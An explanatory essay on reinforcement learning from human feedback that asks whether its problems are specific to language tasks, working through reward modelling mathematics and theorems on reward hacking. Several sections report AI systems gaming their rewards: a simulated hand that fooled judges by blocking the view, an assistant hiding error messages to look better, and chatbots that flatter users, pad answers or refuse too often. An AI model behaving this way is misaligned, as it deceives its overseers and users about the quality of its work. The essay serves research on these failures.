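# Are the difficulties of human feedback and reward modelling specific to language tasks or general to RLHF?

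## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works, and what is in dispute

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems for tasks where people can recognise good work but cannot easily define it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a formula that scores the system's behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to increase this score, called the reward. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. Nobody has such a formula for a helpful answer or an attractive picture, so RLHF uses people's judgements instead. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which sample they would prefer, and those predictions then serve as the reward for training the system.

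OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all used the method on their chatbots, and its problems are well known from that work. Judges disagree with one another and overlook mistakes. The model that predicts their judgements relies on the wrong features. The system being trained learns to produce bad outputs that score well. Some researchers attribute these problems to the nature of language tasks, while others think they come from the method itself and would arise in any field. The answer affects how much a developer of household robots should learn from work on chatbots, and whether results from video game experiments, which are cheap and easy to check, apply to chatbots at all.

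### The three steps

RLHF starts with an existing *policy*, a system that chooses what to say or do. For a chatbot, this is a language model trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. For a simulated robot, it may be a neural network with random weights that makes the limbs twitch.

Developers first draw samples from the policy and ask people to judge them. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write each judgement as a function of the person, the sample and random noise. Most projects ask the person to compare two samples because, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Numerical ratings would carry more information,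 but Casper and colleagues point out that people calibrate them poorly and are swayed by the order of the samples. Comparisons, however, don't show how strongly the person preferred the winner.

The second step fits a *reward model* to these preference data. A reward model takes any output and returns a single number. For language, engineers usually take a pretrained language model, remove its final layer, and attach a new one that produces a score. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the standard one goes back to a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person prefers output A to output B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

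$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) includes an exercise in which two outputs have rewards of 3.0 and 1.2. The difference is 1.8, so the chance that a judge picks the higher-scoring output is $1/(1 + e^{-1.8})$, or about 0.86. If the rewards were equal, the chance would be 0.5.

Training works through the formula in reverse. The developers have the choices and want the rewards, so the computer adjusts the reward model until the choices people made come out as probable as possible. In practice it minimises a loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the current rewards give to each recorded choice:

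$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the judge picked the output with reward 3.0, the loss on that pair is −log 0.86, or 0.15, and training moves the two rewards slightly further apart. If the judge picked the other output, the loss is −log 0.14, or 1.95, and training pushes the rewards towards each other about six times as strongly as it pushed them apart in the first case.

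The formula's predictions depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward of 3.0 has no meaning by itself. The formula also turns disagreement among judges into a small difference in reward. If 70 out of 100 judges prefer A, the best fit is a gap of log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, whether all 100 were nearly undecided or 70 strongly preferred A and 30 strongly preferred the other option.

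Casper and colleagues give an example in which the worse option gets the higher reward because comparisons don't record how strongly the judge prefers one option to another. The judge always values actions of type A at 1. Actions of type B are valued at 10 in 40% of cases, but at 0 in the other 60% because the judge overlooks their value. Type B is better on average, at 4, but type A wins 60% of the comparisons and so gets the higher reward. The example applies equally to sentences, pictures and robot movements.

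In the third step, the reward model replaces the judges. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A computer can score far more outputs than people could compare, but the reward model is fitted to a limited sample of comparisons. A policy trained hard for high scores tends to produce outputs unlike any that the judges compared, and the scores for those outputs may mean very little. Casper and colleagues report that language models often learn to produce nonsense when nothing constrains them.

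What usually holds them back is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. With the penalty, the policy trains to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

averaged over the prompts or situations $x$ in the training set. Here $y$ is an output, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model it started as. The left-hand term is the average score. To get the divergence, take each output of the new policy, ask how many times more likely it has become than under the starting model, and average the logarithms of those ratios. The number $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

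The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so the probabilities add up to one. Suppose again that two outputs have rewards 3.0 and 1.2, and that the starting model produces each of them half the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy produces the higher-scoring output 86% of the time. With $\beta = 10$ the figure is 54%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is almost 100%. So a high $\beta$ limits both the damage from a bad reward model and the benefit from a good one. The penalty makes most sense when the starting model is worth staying close to, which is true of a pretrained chatbot but not of a game player that begins with random moves.

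Developers can repeat the steps in a loop, with people judging new outputs as the policy changes, or they can finish the reward model before training the policy. Casper and colleagues note that language-model projects often take the second approach. The reward model is then least accurate on the kinds of outputs the policy is learning to produce, unless the developers stop to collect new judgements.

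### What people judge in four kinds of task

The mathematics leaves open what an output is. Typical cases look like this:

| Task | One output | One judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat assistant | A written reply to a prompt | Which of two replies to the same prompt is better |
| Image generator | A picture made from a written description | Which of two pictures for the same description is better |
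| Video game | A short clip of play | Which of two clips shows better play, or a tie |
| Robot | A short clip of the machine moving, real or simulated | Which of two clips comes closer to the task, or a tie |

Liu and colleagues' chat assistant example comes from PRISM, a collection of people's feedback on many language models. A person asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model replied with the name Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, said that this was correct as of its last update, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer reply. The reason could have been the correct name, the full sentences or the modest tone, but the recorded choice doesn't show which. A reward model needs many such pairs to separate the three, and even many pairs may not be enough if correct answers in the data also tend to be long and polite.

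In games and robotics, people compare segments of a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions that an agent passes through. *RENEW* (2026) describes the usual method, which uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as for text, with a label of 0 or 1 for a preference and 0.5 for a tie. *RENEW* itself applies the formula to repairing a learned simulator, so the judgements there concern how faithfully the simulator predicts the world.

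What the judge can see depends on the task. In an experiment that Casper and colleagues recount, people watched flat video of a simulated robotic hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, and on a flat screen the judges could not tell this from progress towards a grasp. Someone who reads a chatbot's reply can see every word but often cannot see the facts that the words are about, so the two cases may be more alike than they seem.

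### From games to chatbots

Researchers used human feedback to train game players and simulated robots before anyone tried it on language models. In TAMER, a system from 2009, human trainers scored an agent's actions and the agent learned a model of the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern method to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours instead of from numerical rewards. The usual point of reference is a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games and simulated control tasks from comparisons of short clips. Lambert dates the earliest work on language models to 2019. Summarisation came next, then InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, and ChatGPT at the end of that year. Image generators followed from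 about 2023, the year of the earliest image preference datasets listed in *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026). Christiano's team called their work preference-based reinforcement learning. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, the term RLHF arrived in papers from 2021 and 2022, after work on language models had begun. A search for the method's problems under that name is therefore likely to find mostly problems with text.

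### Where researchers place the blame

Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, make the most direct case that the difficulties are specific to language. They wanted to train translation programs and similar systems on feedback from ordinary users. They attribute a series of challenges to "the nature of NLP tasks" (natural language processing), including the huge number of possible outputs, and to the constraints of production systems, which serve live users. But those production constraints also apply outside language. An online shop that recommends shoes has live users too, and cannot show them bad recommendations to test how they respond.

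Casper and colleagues catalogued many problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy. They focus mainly on language models, but they don't name language as one of the origins when they sort the problems by origin.

They write that some problems are rather unique to RLHF, and give the joint training of the reward model and the policy as an example. The policy determines which outputs the judges compare, and their judgements determine how the policy changes next. If the reward model overrates some feature, the policy produces more of it in the next batch of samples. Features that the reward model underrates gradually drop out of the samples, so the judges have little chance to correct the mistake.

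They see many other problems as instances of broader ones in machine learning. Reinforcement learning is unstable and its results are hard to reproduce, whatever the reward. Even when every reward in training is correct, a policy can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently if that goal happened to coincide with the right one during training. Policies also tend to fail under deliberate attack. Opponents built for the purpose beat superhuman game-playing agents, much as cleverly written prompts get around a chatbot's restrictions.

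Other difficulties belong to alignment itself, the general problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. One example is choosing whose values to build in. When two groups of people want opposite things, one reward function cannot satisfy both, even with a better method of fitting it.

This classification is weak evidence in the dispute. Casper and colleagues give it only a few sentences, with an example or two for each origin, and do not apply it to the whole catalogue. They also did not set out to test whether language was an origin, so its absence from the list does not show that it isn't one. The cases in the catalogue are better evidence, and they come from several fields. The nonsense text, for example, comes from language models, and the misplaced hand from simulated robotics. The catalogue's more prominent division, between "tractable" and "fundamental" problems, concerns a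 different question. They call a problem fundamental if developers could overcome it only by giving up RLHF, and such a problem could still occur only with text.

Kaufmann and colleagues approach RLHF from control tasks. They treat it as one method with uses in language, image generation, games, continuous control and robotics, and they describe its risks for agents in general, which might learn to manipulate their human teachers or exploit errors in the teachers' judgement. This seems to support the view that the difficulties are general, although the survey concentrates on systems that learn the reward interactively, with people giving judgements while the agent trains. Many chatbot projects instead finish the reward model before they use it to train the chatbot. If a difficulty is common with chatbots and rare in the work the survey covers, the cause could be this difference in procedure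 rather than language.

More recent authors mostly take a position in passing. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, come closest to a plain answer. Reward hacking means scoring highly by exploiting faults in the reward instead of doing the task well. They argue that every practical reward, whether it comes from people, an AI judge or an automatic test, reduces a complicated aim to a simple score, so very different outputs receive the same score. For example, a flawed checker can give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score, and training then drifts towards whichever is easier to produce. On this account, a long-winded chatbot and an image generator that overdoes the contrast have the same fault. In each case, a surface feature was correlated with approval in the data, remained in the score, and became more pronounced with training.

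Wang and colleagues call this a hypothesis, and it serves mainly to organise known cases. But they also write that large models bring "qualitatively new and systemic risks", because they work in open-ended spaces and can reason about their own evaluation. This second claim is about capability, though it is easy to mistake for a claim about language because the most capable general systems are built on language models.

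Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that no RLHF system can simultaneously represent a diverse population, stay computationally tractable and remain robust to manipulation and changing conditions. They write about language models throughout. Their opening example is a direct, assertive reply that raters in San Francisco call helpful and raters in Tokyo call harmful because it breaks norms of politeness. They estimate that current practice uses thousands of judgements from fairly similar raters, and that worldwide representation would take tens of millions. However, their definitions refer only to people, policies and the value people place on policies, so they would apply equally to a fleet of delivery robots. The argument also depends on a very large population and a wide range of possible disturbances, so it has little force for a machine with a single owner, even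 if that machine uses language.

Bista takes an intermediate position, arguing that preference learning is not limited to language but that fixed metrics score language poorly. This suggests a selection effect. Developers turn to human judgement when they have no good formula for scoring a task, which is usually the case with language. The tasks on which people seriously use RLHF would then be the hard-to-check ones in every field, and most of them would be language tasks.

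### Three meanings of "specific to language"

Part of the disagreement is about what "specific to language" means. The phrase can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence: that a difficulty occurs only in language tasks, that it occurs elsewhere too but is worse in language tasks, or that it comes from conditions that usually accompany language tasks but could also arise without them.

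The claim that a difficulty occurs *only* in language is the easiest to refute, because one clear case from a game or a robot is enough. The robotic hand, for example, is a counterexample to the idea that only text can fool its judges. Supporting the claim is harder, because someone would have to search other fields with comparable effort and fail to find the difficulty. So far, researchers have searched more in language. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers automatic rewards for models that handle both images and text, describes reward hacking as widely studied in text-only settings and underexplored in multimodal ones. A long list of examples from language may therefore reflect little more than where people have looked.

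Whether the claim holds also depends on how one describes the difficulty. Bista lists common failures of RLHF: the model becomes verbose, refuses too often or flatters the user; the reward rises while human preference falls; and the reward model is overconfident because its data were narrow. Verbosity and flattery require language, but the reward can rise while human preference falls in tasks without it. Verbosity is also one form of a wider fault, rewarding a surface feature that happened to accompany good answers. Calling the difficulty verbosity confines it to language by definition, although the wider fault could occur in any task. The wider description is more useful for this dispute because an engineer with a new kind of task wants to know what problems to expect, and a definition does not help with that.

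To show that a difficulty is *worse* in language, researchers need to measure it on a common scale, such as how far judges agree beyond chance or how much real performance a policy loses as it trains against an imperfect reward model. They would also have to match the number of judgements, the skill of the judges and the size of the models. Even then, they may lack a true measure of performance for one of the tasks. Researchers can hide a game's score from the agent during training and consult it afterwards, but there is no such score for advice to a worried patient. Casper and colleagues note that where the true reward is unknown, developers test a reward model by training a policy on it and then evaluating the policy's output. This test relies on human approval, as the training did, so judges can miss the same mistakes again.

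Testing the claim about *accompanying conditions* requires experiments that vary the conditions separately. Language tasks tend to combine many of them: no known true reward, many acceptable answers, a single score for a long output, a pretrained model as the starting point, judges with different backgrounds, and often a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. Any of these could occur in a task without words. If one of them causes a difficulty, removing it from a language task should reduce the difficulty, and adding it to a game should produce it. The robotic hand example already offers some support for the claim, since the trouble came from a flat view of a three-dimensional scene, and a second camera might have prevented it. If a difficulty persists in text however researchers vary the conditions, and does not appear in games and pictures under the same conditions, language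 itself is the more likely cause.

A difficulty can be worse in language because of the conditions that accompany language tasks, so evidence for one of these claims need not count against the other. But the practical advice depends on the cause. If the cause is the text itself, a company that trains image generators can largely ignore the experience of chatbot developers. If the cause is a varied public with conflicting tastes, that company should expect the same trouble, while developers of a chatbot for one small team of specialists might avoid most of it.

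## What mathematical results show for any kind of task

Most theorems about RLHF concern outputs, judges and scores in the abstract, so they apply to sentences, pictures and robot movements alike, provided the task meets their assumptions. A proof that a difficulty can arise in general therefore shows that it is not specific to language. The assumptions still need checking, because a chat reply may meet them more or less closely than a game does.

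### Many rewards fit the same comparisons

Even unlimited comparisons from a judge who follows the assumed choice model exactly do not determine the reward. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what such comparisons leave undetermined. They assume finitely many states and actions, a reward at every step, and a judge who compares trajectories by their return according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The return is the sum of a trajectory's step rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$.

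Under the formula, each difference in return produces its own choice frequency, so the frequencies reveal the differences. Comparisons of complete trajectories therefore fix every return up to a constant. But different step rewards can add up to the same returns. Take any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with the same number for every starting state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ like this:

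$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Potential shaping adds terms to the reward that cancel along a trajectory, leaving only a constant set by where the trajectory starts. Ignoring discounting, for example, a robot might gain five points on entering a doorway and lose them on leaving it. No comparison can detect this change, and it never alters which policy is best. Comparisons also leave undetermined the rewards for transitions that never happen, which is harmless unless conditions change and those transitions begin to occur.

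A judge who makes no mistakes reveals less about how much outcomes are worth than one who errs more often on close calls, because the error rates show the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel safely, which is worth 1, or try a shortcut that is worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The shortcut is better because it averages 5. If its success were worth only 1.5, it would average 0.75, and the safe route would be better. An error-free judge ranks the three outcomes in the same order in both cases, so the comparisons cannot show which route is better.

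Chat is an easy case if each reply to a prompt gets a single score, because there are no step rewards to rearrange and only a constant for each prompt remains undetermined. Error-free judges would still cause a problem, because their comparisons would give only the order of the scores, and the best policy under a KL penalty also depends on how far apart the scores are.

A change of environment makes the ambiguity worse. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from demonstrations can take arbitrary values wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Rewards learned from comparisons transfer better, but comparisons still don't determine the reward for transitions that were impossible before. This matters for a robot that moves from a simulator to a real kitchen. Adding a word to a text works the same way everywhere, so the problem affects a chatbot mainly when it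 starts to use tools.

### Judges who differ in ways the reward model cannot see

Judges' choices depend on information the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the judge is, which instructions they followed, or whether they made a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this hidden context. They prove that when it is present, standard reward learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting score that equals the average share of comparisons an output wins against the others.

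The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give any output any reward. When the loss is at its minimum, each output's predicted average win rate matches its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. The predicted rate rises with the output's reward, so outputs with higher actual win rates must receive higher rewards.

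The example of the overlooked value from Casper and colleagues shows how much damage this can do. The judge values A at 1 and B at either 10 or 0, averaging 4. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the best fit puts A's reward log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above B's. If a policy starts by choosing each option half the time, its outputs are worth 2.5 on average by the judge's own valuations. After training with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy under this reward chooses A 60% of the time, and the average falls to 2.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, it chooses A 98% of the time, and the average falls to 1.05. If B still had its value when the judge overlooked it, the loss is even greater.

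More comparisons would only measure the 60% more precisely, and a better algorithm could not find the right answer from the same data. If the judge valued B at 2 instead of 10 in the favourable cases, B would average 0.8 and A would be the better option, but A would still win 60% of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no deterministic method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons with hidden context. Numerical ratings would recover the correct order in this example, if people could give them reliably.

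The ranking also depends on what else the judges compare. If we add an option C that the judge always values at 5, A loses every comparison with C, while B wins 40% of them. A's average win rate is then 30% and B's is 40%, so B overtakes A even though the judge's opinion of both is unchanged.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that hidden context does no harm to the ranking if it affects every output in the same way. Specifically, the learned order matches the order of average values when the deviations from the average are independent and identically distributed across outputs, and small deviations in either direction are possible. Ordinary carelessness may come close to meeting these conditions, but their example of a college admissions assistant does not meet them. Most of the assistant's users come from wealthier families and slightly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme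 for low-income students. The reward model therefore learns to favour answers that leave the grants out, even though the information matters enormously to a minority of users.

Language tasks have hidden context. In a dataset collected by Anthropic, raters judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on the mixture has no information about which standard applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models trained on this dataset on pairs of replies to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgements scored the harmful reply higher on 3.7% of prompts, one trained only on the helpfulness judgements on 52.4%, and one trained on both on 25.1%. The cause was that raters were given different instructions, which could happen just as easily in a task with pictures.

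The theorem's other assumptions fit language badly. Nobody compares every possible reply with every other. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that election candidates are separate items, whereas outputs lie in a vast structured space and the data change as the model does. Dong and Yu (2026) address part of this problem in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. No single reward can fit pooled judgements that form a cycle, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But a reward model scores an internal representation of each reply, and that representation determines which replies count as different. A coarser representation can hide the cycle, but it loses distinctions that judges care about. Dong and Yu show that training the representation and the reward together does not guarantee the best balance.

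Other recent results suggest that much of the problem comes from the form of the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of judge, and that rankings of three or more outputs are necessary. For example, suppose half the judges rank three pictures A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Judges then split evenly on every pair. They would also split evenly if half ranked the pictures A, C, B and the other half B, C, A, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish the two populations. Full rankings can, because only the second population includes judges who put B first.

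A reward model can also represent disagreement by predicting the average and spread of each output's value. Comparisons alone cannot determine these, because doubling every average and every spread leaves the predicted choices the same. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that two extra yes-or-no labels per output are enough to determine them, each recording whether the output's value exceeds a fixed threshold. The method does not depend on the outputs being text, although the paper is aimed at language models.

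Judges may also have reasons to misreport their preferences, as voters do under a Borda count. In the model of *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), a judge who can only vote for one side of each comparison gains nothing by lying, but if choice frequencies also reflect how strong a preference is, a judge can gain by misstating that strength.

### When judges see only part of what happened

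*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a judge who is consistent and knows what they want but cannot see everything. The policy has access to the full state of the world. The judge forms a belief about what happened from an observation, and compares trajectories by the return the judge expects under that belief. If the same events always produce the same observation, RLHF with unlimited data leads to the policy that looks best to the judge.

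One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software and can suppress error messages. Suppose a working installation is worth 10, a failure with a visible error −5, and a failure with a hidden error −8, because the user doesn't know there is anything to fix. Half of all attempts fail, so an honest assistant is worth 2.5 on average and one that hides errors is worth 1. But when the log doesn't mention the installation, the judge thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0. The judge therefore values the silent log at −1.6, and the assistant that hides errors appears to be worth 4.2, so RLHF selects it over the honest one. In this example, honesty would look better only if the judge put the chance of a hidden failure above 62.5%.

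Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when a policy looks better to the judge than the truly best policy does and the judge overestimates it by more. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real value to stop the judge from underestimating it. A doctoral student does this by spending a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to plan the next steps. In the software example, the assistant prints long logs that the user doesn't want because the judge is suspicious.

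Their main theorem is that if RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one, at least one of these failures must occur. The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so the gap between its apparent and true value is larger. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the chosen policy must have a larger overestimate, which is deceptive inflation, a smaller underestimate, which is overjustification, or both.

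Better modelling of the judge helps in some cases. If developers knew exactly what the judge believes after each observation, they could correct for those beliefs, except where two different returns would lead to the same choices. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the judge's choices determine only an average of the values of those two outcomes. In four small simulated tests, the standard method never found the best policy, while a method given the judge's true beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory did not determine whether the method would succeed there.

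The theorem applies to any task in which the judge can't see something that matters. It covers the simulated hand that only appeared to grasp, and a chatbot that summarises web pages the user never opens. It doesn't apply to a poem whose whole value lies in the words on the page, so the poem is a safer case than the hand even though writing it is a language task.

### When no proxy is completely safe

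A proxy is a reward used in place of the true one, whether a programmer wrote it or a reward model learned it. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if there are two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. If a proxy is unhackable, increasing its score can never lower the true reward.

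Their cleaning robot example shows that incomplete proxies can pass this test. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, and the robot's only choice is which rooms to clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy can act at random and training can adjust the probabilities freely, an unhackable proxy in any finite environment must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, with weights that depend on how often it takes each action in each state. Under each reward, value therefore has a constant slope across the space of possible weights. If the two slopes point in even slightly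 different directions, some change in the weights raises the policy's value under one reward and lowers it under the other.

Language models meet these assumptions well. They give every possible next word some probability, training adjusts those probabilities in tiny steps, and a limit on length makes the set of texts finite. Many game-playing programs and robot controllers also use random policies, though continuous movements are not a finite set.

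However, the result is weaker than it sounds, because a proxy can be hackable even when maximising it produces the best reply. Suppose three replies have true values 0, 1 and 3, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. The proxy ranks the replies correctly, and maximising it produces the best one. But a policy that gives the best reply 45% of the time and the worst 55% has a proxy score of 0.9 and a true value of 1.35, while a policy that always gives the middle reply scores 1 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value, so the proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

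They prove that useful unhackable proxies do exist for a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in that theorem, which should require the policies to differ in more than one direction. With only two policies, a second reward can only rank them the same way as the first, reverse the ranking or rate them equally, so no useful simplification is possible. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that train inside a learned simulator, and finds no matching guarantee there for finite lists. This extension matters most in robotics and games, where learned simulators are common.

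### Why a small average error can ruin a policy

Developers usually test a reward model on outputs like those in its training data. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reflects this in a more practical definition of hacking. Under this definition, a proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward over the starting policy's behaviour. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it produces a policy that earns less true reward than the starting one. In the paper's driving example, the optimised policy earns less true reward than typical human driving.

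In a hypothetical system, the quality of ordinary outputs follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores all of them perfectly. One output in 10,000 is bad, with a true quality of −5, but the reward model gives it 15. The average error is only 0.002, and the correlation between score and quality is about 0.98. A test on a few thousand outputs might not reveal the fault.

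With $\beta = 1$, the best policy still multiplies the probability of each bad output by $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million, before rescaling, so more than 99% of its outputs are bad. With $\beta = 10$, bad outputs stay below one in 2,000, but the ordinary outputs improve by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

The calculation needs only a starting distribution, a score and a penalty. *GARDO* (2025) uses the same formula for image generators. If two pictures were equally likely at first, the one with the higher score becomes more likely than the other, even if it is the worse picture. Language, images and long sequences of robot movements all allow an enormous number of rare outputs in which an error could go unnoticed.

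*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proves that, under a certain condition, the optimised policy still improves on the starting one. It assumes that developers know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward, and plans for the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. The method replaces the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which squares the change in each output's relative probability. In the example above, the ruined policy has a KL divergence of about 9 from the starting model and a chi-squared divergence of about 9,900, so the newer penalty is much larger when a rare output becomes far more likely. The method is harder to apply when the correlation is difficult to measure. Researchers can calculate it when the true reward is a game score, but for chat replies they need further human judgements.

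*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts with a faulty proxy reward and corrects it using human feedback. It proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that maximises the repaired reward cannot do worse than the reference policy. This guarantee is weaker than unhackability, so it does not contradict the impossibility theorem.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a theorem that, as optimisation becomes stronger, true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, under conditions the paper describes as very general. Developers could then look for the peak and stop there. However, the result must depend heavily on some restriction on how quality relates to score. If scores follow a bell curve and quality rises and falls repeatedly as the score increases, true reward also rises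 and falls repeatedly as optimisation becomes stronger.

### When the KL penalty fails

In the example of the bad outputs, a strong enough KL penalty kept the damage small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

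The proof constructs a policy that almost always behaves like the starting model but occasionally produces an output whose score is inflated by a huge error. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds $t$ is $1/t^3$. The starting model then produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion outputs. A policy that produces them once in a thousand outputs raises the average score by at least about 1, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.013. If the policy instead produces errors above a million once in a million outputs, the average score rises by as much and the divergence drops to about 0.00003. The policy can therefore reach any average score with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its outputs, and so its average quality, stay as they were.

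The trick doesn't work when errors are light-tailed. If the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same change at a threshold of 1,000 requires a divergence of about 1, and raising the threshold doesn't reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes true quality rise without limit.

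Language tasks fit this theorem unusually well. The version for policies assumes that each action has only one possible result and that the return depends only on the final state. Adding a word to a text always gives the same longer text, and the reward model scores only the finished reply. This version doesn't cover a game with dice or a robot on a slippery floor, because the same action can have different results. An image generator that produces a whole picture in one action meets the assumption about results. A finite set of texts cannot strictly have a heavy-tailed distribution of scores, but Kwa and colleagues argue that scores can behave as if they were heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

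They then looked for heavy tails in two openly available reward models for language. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) with each model, used one of the models to score 16,000 texts from a chatbot, and searched for texts with extreme scores. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. The best text the search found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. So this mechanism probably doesn't explain the over-optimisation that others had already measured with text.

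Kwa and colleagues suspect the explanation is that error depends on quality. In their small example, true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Outputs within one standard deviation of average get random errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other outputs get no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as one selects for higher and higher scores, the average quality of the selected outputs falls back to zero, because the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors.

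Capping the reward prevents the heavy-tailed failure, but the drawbacks of a cap depend on the task. Researchers working on Atari games routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards, however, would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Why comparisons need not make learning harder

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that under favourable assumptions, learning from preferences is not much harder than ordinary reinforcement learning. They assume that a true reward governs the judge's choices and that the developers' set of candidate rewards includes it. They also assume that the developers know the curve linking reward differences to choice probabilities, and that this curve has some slope everywhere, as the Bradley–Terry curve does.

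One method places an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. The interface keeps a list of the reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs a score for a new trajectory, and the remaining functions all give roughly the same one, the interface returns that score without consulting the judge. Otherwise, the judge repeatedly compares the new trajectory with one fixed trajectory, and the interface turns the win rate into a score and removes the functions that no longer fit. The algorithm needs no more experience of the environment than it would with a true reward, provided it tolerates small errors in the scores. The number of questions to the judge depends on how complicated the reward is, not on how long the algorithm trains.

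That number can still be enormous. The bound grows with the inverse square of the curve's smallest slope, and the Bradley–Terry curve is nearly flat for large differences. The inverse square is about 26 if returns differ by at most 1, but nearly 500 million if they can differ by 10. This is a worst-case bound, but it suggests that judges should compare short clips or similar outputs, where differences are small. Repeated comparisons also help only if the errors are independent, and a person who answers the same question twice will probably repeat any mistake.

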